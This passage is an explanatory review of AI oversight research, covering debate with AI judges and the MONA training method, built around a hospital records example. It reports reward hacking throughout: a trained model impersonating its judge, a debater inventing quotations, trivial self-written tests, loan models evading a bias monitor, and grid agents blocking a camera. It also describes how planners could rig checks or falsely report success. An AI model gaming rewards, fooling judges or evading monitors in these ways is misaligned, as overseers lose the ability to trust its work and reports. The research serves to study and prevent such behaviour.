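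### Experiments with AI judges

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the problem and the debater's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct and incorrect answers. The last column compares debate with letting the debater defend its answer unopposed.

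| Debater / judge | Task | Each solves alone | Gap, in points | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |
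| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |

Two programming pairs with almost the same gap had very different results, so the gap alone does not predict the gain. Debate helped when the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the opponent's points instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers.

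Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit. None of these experiments had debaters split a claim level by level, so they don't test the long path that the theory relies on. Carro and colleagues also used AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

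Kenton and colleagues used debate as a training signal for a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they trained on mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With an opponent, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which matters for plans because a developer who cannot measure accuracy would not know when to stop training.

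The opponent also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers set word limits of up to 150 words. They also told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for winning, so it learned to quibble anyway. When they weakened the judge, the opponent invented quotations. Allowing the defender a rebuttal recovered most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think trained debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that word limits can stop an opponent from explaining a subtle error. The flaw in the hospital example takes fewer than 50 words to explain, but a flaw that depends on six steps spread over a year might take several pages.

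## Rewarding only the foresight that the supervisor shares

Assistants and debate help a supervisor follow longer plans, but a planner may still learn strategies that no supervisor can follow. Developers could instead remove the planner's incentive to learn such strategies. The most developed version of this idea is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it counts only the immediate result of each action. Any concern for the future has to come from the supervisor's predictions.

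### Approval-directed agents

MONA builds on approval-directed agents, which Christiano proposed in 2014. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its supervisor would rate each action if the supervisor thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This differs from a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to achieve its goal. If an approval-directed agent can see that replacing a log will help in seven months, but the supervisor would see no benefit in it, the agent has no reason to replace the log.

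In a post on the website Arbital, Christiano grouped these agents with agents that do what the user would tell them to do and agents that do what the user would prefer they do. He called all three kinds "act-based" because they serve the user's short-term preferences about how to proceed, such as the hospital's wish to keep a usable log this month.

An approval-directed agent also has little reason to manipulate its supervisor's mood. If one action would make the hospital's committee rate every option two points higher, the agent gains nothing by taking it, because the increase applies equally to all the options it is comparing. Reinforcement learning provides less of this protection because the agent receives the rating that the supervisor actually gives. An action that improves the committee's mood before the rating would earn the extra points.

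### Two sources of foresight

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's score includes the discounted rewards that follow it. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the supervisor's approval:

| Kind of training | Score that the planner learns to maximise, on average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … to the end of the task |
| Myopic | r₀ |
| MONA | r₀ + A |

Here A is the approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The immediate reward r₀ is sometimes zero, as when a step only prepares for later work.

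In a post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways a planner can acquire foresight. With foresight via optimisation, later rewards reinforce the earlier actions that led to them, whether or not anyone understands the connection. With foresight via reward, a person predicts which actions will be useful and rewards them immediately. Ordinary training relies mainly on foresight via optimisation, while MONA relies only on foresight via reward.

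The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The supervisor can read the planner's explanation, run a forecasting exercise or spend weeks researching the likely effects, but cannot wait for the result and then change the score. The supervisor can use the results of earlier steps, so the committee could look at how the copying went in month 3 before judging a proposal for month 4.

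MONA is easily confused with process supervision, which rewards each step instead of only the final answer. That term once covered MONA too, but it now mostly refers to training that rewards each step and also adds later rewards to that step's score. A planner trained this way learns to take steps that look good and lead to high rewards later, so it can still learn to set up a trick.

### Hacking a reward in one step or in several

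Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, an agent takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, it earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary and no single step is sufficient. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that its next action can depend on. A chatbot that flatters a user is an example of the single-step kind. The hospital planner's trick is multi-step because it needs both the summary and the check.

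MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking. To show why, Farquhar and colleagues draw diagrams with an arrow from each action to the situation it produces, from each situation to the next, and from each situation to a reward. An agent has a control incentive over something in the diagram if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. An agent making a single decision has this incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its score.

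Their Theorem 3.1 compares the two kinds of training. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over the situation its action produces, every later situation, and all the rewards along the way. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the situation its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval. In the hospital's case, a chain of arrows still leads from month 2 to the check in month 9. But under MONA the reward in month 9 doesn't count towards the score for month 2, so training gives the planner no reason to prepare the check.

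The theorem concerns what training rewards, and a trained network may behave in ways that training never rewarded. A MONA agent also has an incentive to control the supervisor's approval, so it can still gain by making a bad action look good.

### Tests that the planner writes for itself

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained ten times with each method on 649 problems and used another 500 for evaluation. They told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that it would start badly and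 have room to improve.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The model with ordinary training scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on good tests that it had never seen.

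The rating for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so the trick lost the agent little reward. Under ordinary training, an agent would gain by giving up its whole rating for the tests if its program then passed two more of them. MONA removes this incentive because it trains each step only on that step's own reward.

But trivial tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA model avoided them. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, raised this with David Lindner, a member of the MONA team, in June 2025. Lindner thought the rater probably also favoured thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone, but he expected trivial and thorough tests to earn about the same reward in that case. Training would then favour neither, and the kind of test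 the model wrote would depend on its initial habits. If he is right, MONA's success here depended on a supervisor with at least a slight preference for good tests.

Some models also found a single-step trick, writing a program that listed the right answer for each test instead of solving the problem. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA would not have.

### Decisions about loans

In the second experiment, the same model summarised an invented loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan, using only its summary. The decision was not supposed to depend on one personal characteristic of the applicant, and a monitor penalised any summary that referred to it. The researchers built the data so that this characteristic always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time.

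In all five runs with each method, the models quickly learned to write summaries that satisfied the monitor. The models with ordinary training still scored higher than should have been possible without using the characteristic. When the researchers changed only that characteristic in an application, these models did much worse, so it was affecting their decisions. The MONA models scored about as well as was possible from the finances alone, and the same change made no difference to them.

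This is good evidence that ordinary training can defeat a monitor, but it doesn't show much about the value of approval. In one version, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded summaries for mentioning the characteristic, but the results were broadly the same. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning it. MONA still rewards the second step for using any trace of the characteristic that a summary happens to contain. Lindner thought stronger training might make this happen, though he was unsure.

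### Blocking the camera

The language-model experiments had only two steps, so the third experiment used a simple simulated world that allowed up to 50. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. This earns almost an extra point, and even 20 extra steps would lose the agent only 0.2 points.

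The researchers calculated the best behaviour exactly instead of training a network, and varied how many steps of future reward the agent counted. For approval, they used the expected future reward of a policy that delivers one box as intended. Moving a box in front of the camera doesn't help that policy, because it would never deliver a second box. An agent that counted only one step of reward plus this approval behaved as intended. As it counted more steps, it began to block the camera, first from the starting positions where blocking it took the fewest moves.

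The same thing happened with small neural networks. The team trained ten with MONA, which learned the intended behaviour, and ten with ordinary training, which learned to block the camera. In another test, they began MONA training with a network that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the trick. This shows that MONA can change which behaviour training rewards, as well as keep a network from discovering the trick.

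The team also built a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents explored such arrangements under ordinary training, but they settled on competing under both methods.

### When approval is noisy

A real supervisor would sometimes approve or disapprove by mistake, so the researchers added random noise to the approval in the camera world. An agent that counted only one step of actual reward then failed more often to deliver any box. Counting more steps made up for this, and even with a large amount of noise, the agent did well over a range of horizons without blocking the camera. Lindner recalled a range of about five to fifteen steps, and said that noise did less harm than he had expected.

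Random noise is a mild error because it is as likely to favour a good action as a bad one. Lindner acknowledged that systematic errors could be worse if they rewarded preparation for a trick. The hospital committee's likely error is systematic, because the committee would accept a sensible reason about copying speed every time.

### When results leak into approval

Checking approval against results to make it more accurate can bring back reward hacking. In one version of the loan experiment, a separate, frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. This removed any reason for the model to cooperate with its own later step, but the model still learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use the forbidden characteristic.

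Theorem 3.1 explains why. If approval depends on a later result, there is again a chain from the action to a reward that counts, this time through the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the hospital, they would be:

| How the committee arrives at its approval of a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the transfer would go if the committee finished it itself | It rejects good steps that only the planner could follow up |
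| It predicts how useful the step will be if the planner continues | It misjudges the step |
| It asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | They may foresee that the check will pass without mentioning why |
| It finishes the transfer itself in a simulation and looks at the result | The planner may steer the committee into completing a trick |
| It lets the planner finish in a simulation | The planner learns any trick that works there |
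| It lets the planner finish the real transfer and scores the result | This is ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. Approval could also move down this list without anyone deciding to change it. If the committee begins to approve of daily summaries because past transfers that used them ended in "transfer verified", its approval now depends partly on the faulty check.

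### Mixing approval with a few steps of results

A developer could also combine approval with a limited amount of real feedback. In what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, the planner learns from the actual rewards of the next M steps, and approval covers whatever comes after them:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(M−1)·r₍M−1₎ + A

Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and setting M to cover the whole task gives ordinary training. If each step of the hospital's plan lasted a month, a planner in month 2 would count the reward for the month 9 check only if M were at least 8. With a smaller M, the planner could still learn from results such as copying speed, but it would get no credit for rigging the check.

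M is hard to choose. In a version of the camera world where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the view, the trick took more steps, so a longer horizon was safe. A developer who hasn't discovered the trick can't know how many steps it takes, so they have to guess cautiously.

More look-ahead doesn't always produce better results either. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths with these rewards:

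| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | +91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only one step of reward takes the upper path and earns 91 points. One that counts two steps compares −9 on the upper path with +9 on the lower and takes the lower path. One that counts all three takes the upper path again. A short-sighted agent can therefore reach a good result by luck, and it could stumble into a trick the same way. For this reason, the researchers could not prove that a shorter horizon always prevents longer tricks, though they think accidental tricks are much less dangerous than those that training optimizes for.

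### The price of staying intelligible

MONA's drawback is that the planner has no incentive to learn good plans that nobody else can recognise as good. Christiano illustrated the choice on the 80,000 Hours podcast with an AI system that recommends a particle accelerator design and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can sign off on the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which permanently rules out many things the system could do for them.

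Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that this was a good example. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it. Filan thought that some of the opening moves AI programs have introduced would be harder to approve, because people see their point only after looking about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to measure how far it could surpass its supervisor. Lindner liked the idea but did not promise to run the experiment.

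In theory, a MONA planner can do better than its supervisor. Suppose a manager would start the hospital's transfer with the largest department and expects to earn a total of 60 points that way. The planner proposes starting with the smallest. The manager hadn't thought of this, but she predicts 70 points if she took over from there, so she approves it more highly. The planner can always choose the manager's own action, so if her predictions are accurate and it makes the best choice at every step, it will on average earn at least as many points as she would. Lindner made the same point about research, where he often recognises a good proposal that he would not have come up with himself.

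How much the planner can gain depends on how well people recognise good steps. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, people barely beat chance at picking the more helpful of two short plans, which suggests that they would not recognise good steps well for some tasks. But the score lost by using MONA may not be worth having, because the model with ordinary training scored higher on its own tests because those tests were trivial.

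Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They thought those systems could do only limited harm, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them. They warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because it favours the behaviour the monitor misses.

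### A supervisor who foresees the result but not the reason

A planner could exploit the outcomes a supervisor imagines as well as real ones. Filan described an argument Richard Ngo made in 2020 about an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. After the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines the finished book, predicts that it will sell well and approves. If the supervisor fails to notice that the imagined book is propaganda for AI, the approval rewards a harmful long-term plan, even though training evaluated only one paragraph.

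Filan argued that the danger arises when a supervisor can predict that an action will lead to a high reward but not how. A supervisor who can't foresee the reward has no special reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad means will disapprove. Lindner agreed but thought the dangerous case less likely than the other two, except with forecasters such as a prediction market.

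This matters for any supervisor that uses an AI adviser. If the hospital's committee asks whether the check in month 9 will pass, a good adviser will predict that the daily summary makes a pass certain. The committee may then approve the summary for that reason, in which case a more accurate forecast has led to a worse decision. The committee would do better to ask whether anyone could list the missing records afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues' rule against using observed results doesn't prevent this mistake, because a forecast of the wrong result can mislead as badly as the result itself.

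### How long should a step be?

MONA does not protect against what a planner does within one step. If an agent works for a week before anyone judges it, it can prepare a trick on Monday and use it on Friday. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up something that people can't reverse. Developers might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. A better supervisor can judge longer steps, so Lindner expects developers to combine MONA with methods such as debate.

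Single-step tricks can be serious. For example, a model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to impersonate its judge. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to find and fix than multi-step ones, because in one step an agent has fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation and less chance to reach situations that nobody understands. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it would fail for a planner capable enough to do great damage in a single short step.

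### Planning learned elsewhere

A model might already know how to plan before MONA training. Language models learn from text written by people who plan, and a developer may have given the model a character that pursues its own aims. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a model might reason about its situation and take a step that commits its later selves to its goals. MONA training wouldn't reward that step, but might not prevent it. It is encouraging that the network unlearned its habit of blocking the camera, but that network was small and the approval did not favour blocking.

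Lindner wanted the next experiments to use realistic agents, so that researchers could measure how much MONA reduces performance. His team had first tried more complicated tasks but could not get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models with any method they used. He expected this to be much easier by mid-2025. He also wanted tests on models that reason at length before answering, because developers often reward only the final answer, which could teach the model to write misleading reasoning.

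### What changes at the hospital

Suppose the committee scores each step as the planner proposes it. In month 2 it gives 6 points for keeping the detailed log and 5 for the daily summary, because a member vaguely prefers fuller records. As before, the later reward for passing the check is worth about 24 points in month 2 if the planner keeps the log and about 48 if it uses the summary:

| Training and committee | Keep the detailed log | Use the daily summary | What the planner learns |
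|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, committee slightly prefers the log | 6 + 24 = 30 | 5 + 48 = 53 | Use the summary |
| MONA, committee slightly prefers the log | 6 | 5 | Keep the log |
| MONA, committee values faster copying | 6 | 8 | Use the summary |

Under ordinary training, the committee would have to prefer the log by more than 24 points for the planner to keep it. Under MONA, a preference of one point is enough, because the planner no longer gains anything in month 2 from a rigged check in month 9. Nobody has to know that the summary would make the check impossible to fail.

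The planner still gains from pleasing the committee in month 2. If the promise of faster copying persuades the members, as in the last row, MONA trains the planner to propose the summary, and the hospital can still lose its records. The planner also has a reason to cheat in month 9 if it runs the check itself and earns points for a pass, since it could simply report "transfer verified".

If the planner submits all twelve months of the five-line plan for approval at once, writing the plan is a single step. The committee's approval then covers the log and the check together, and training rewards whatever combination of the two looks best to the committee. To get MONA's protection, the committee would have to score the month 2 change to the log separately, before the planner receives any reward for the rest of the plan.
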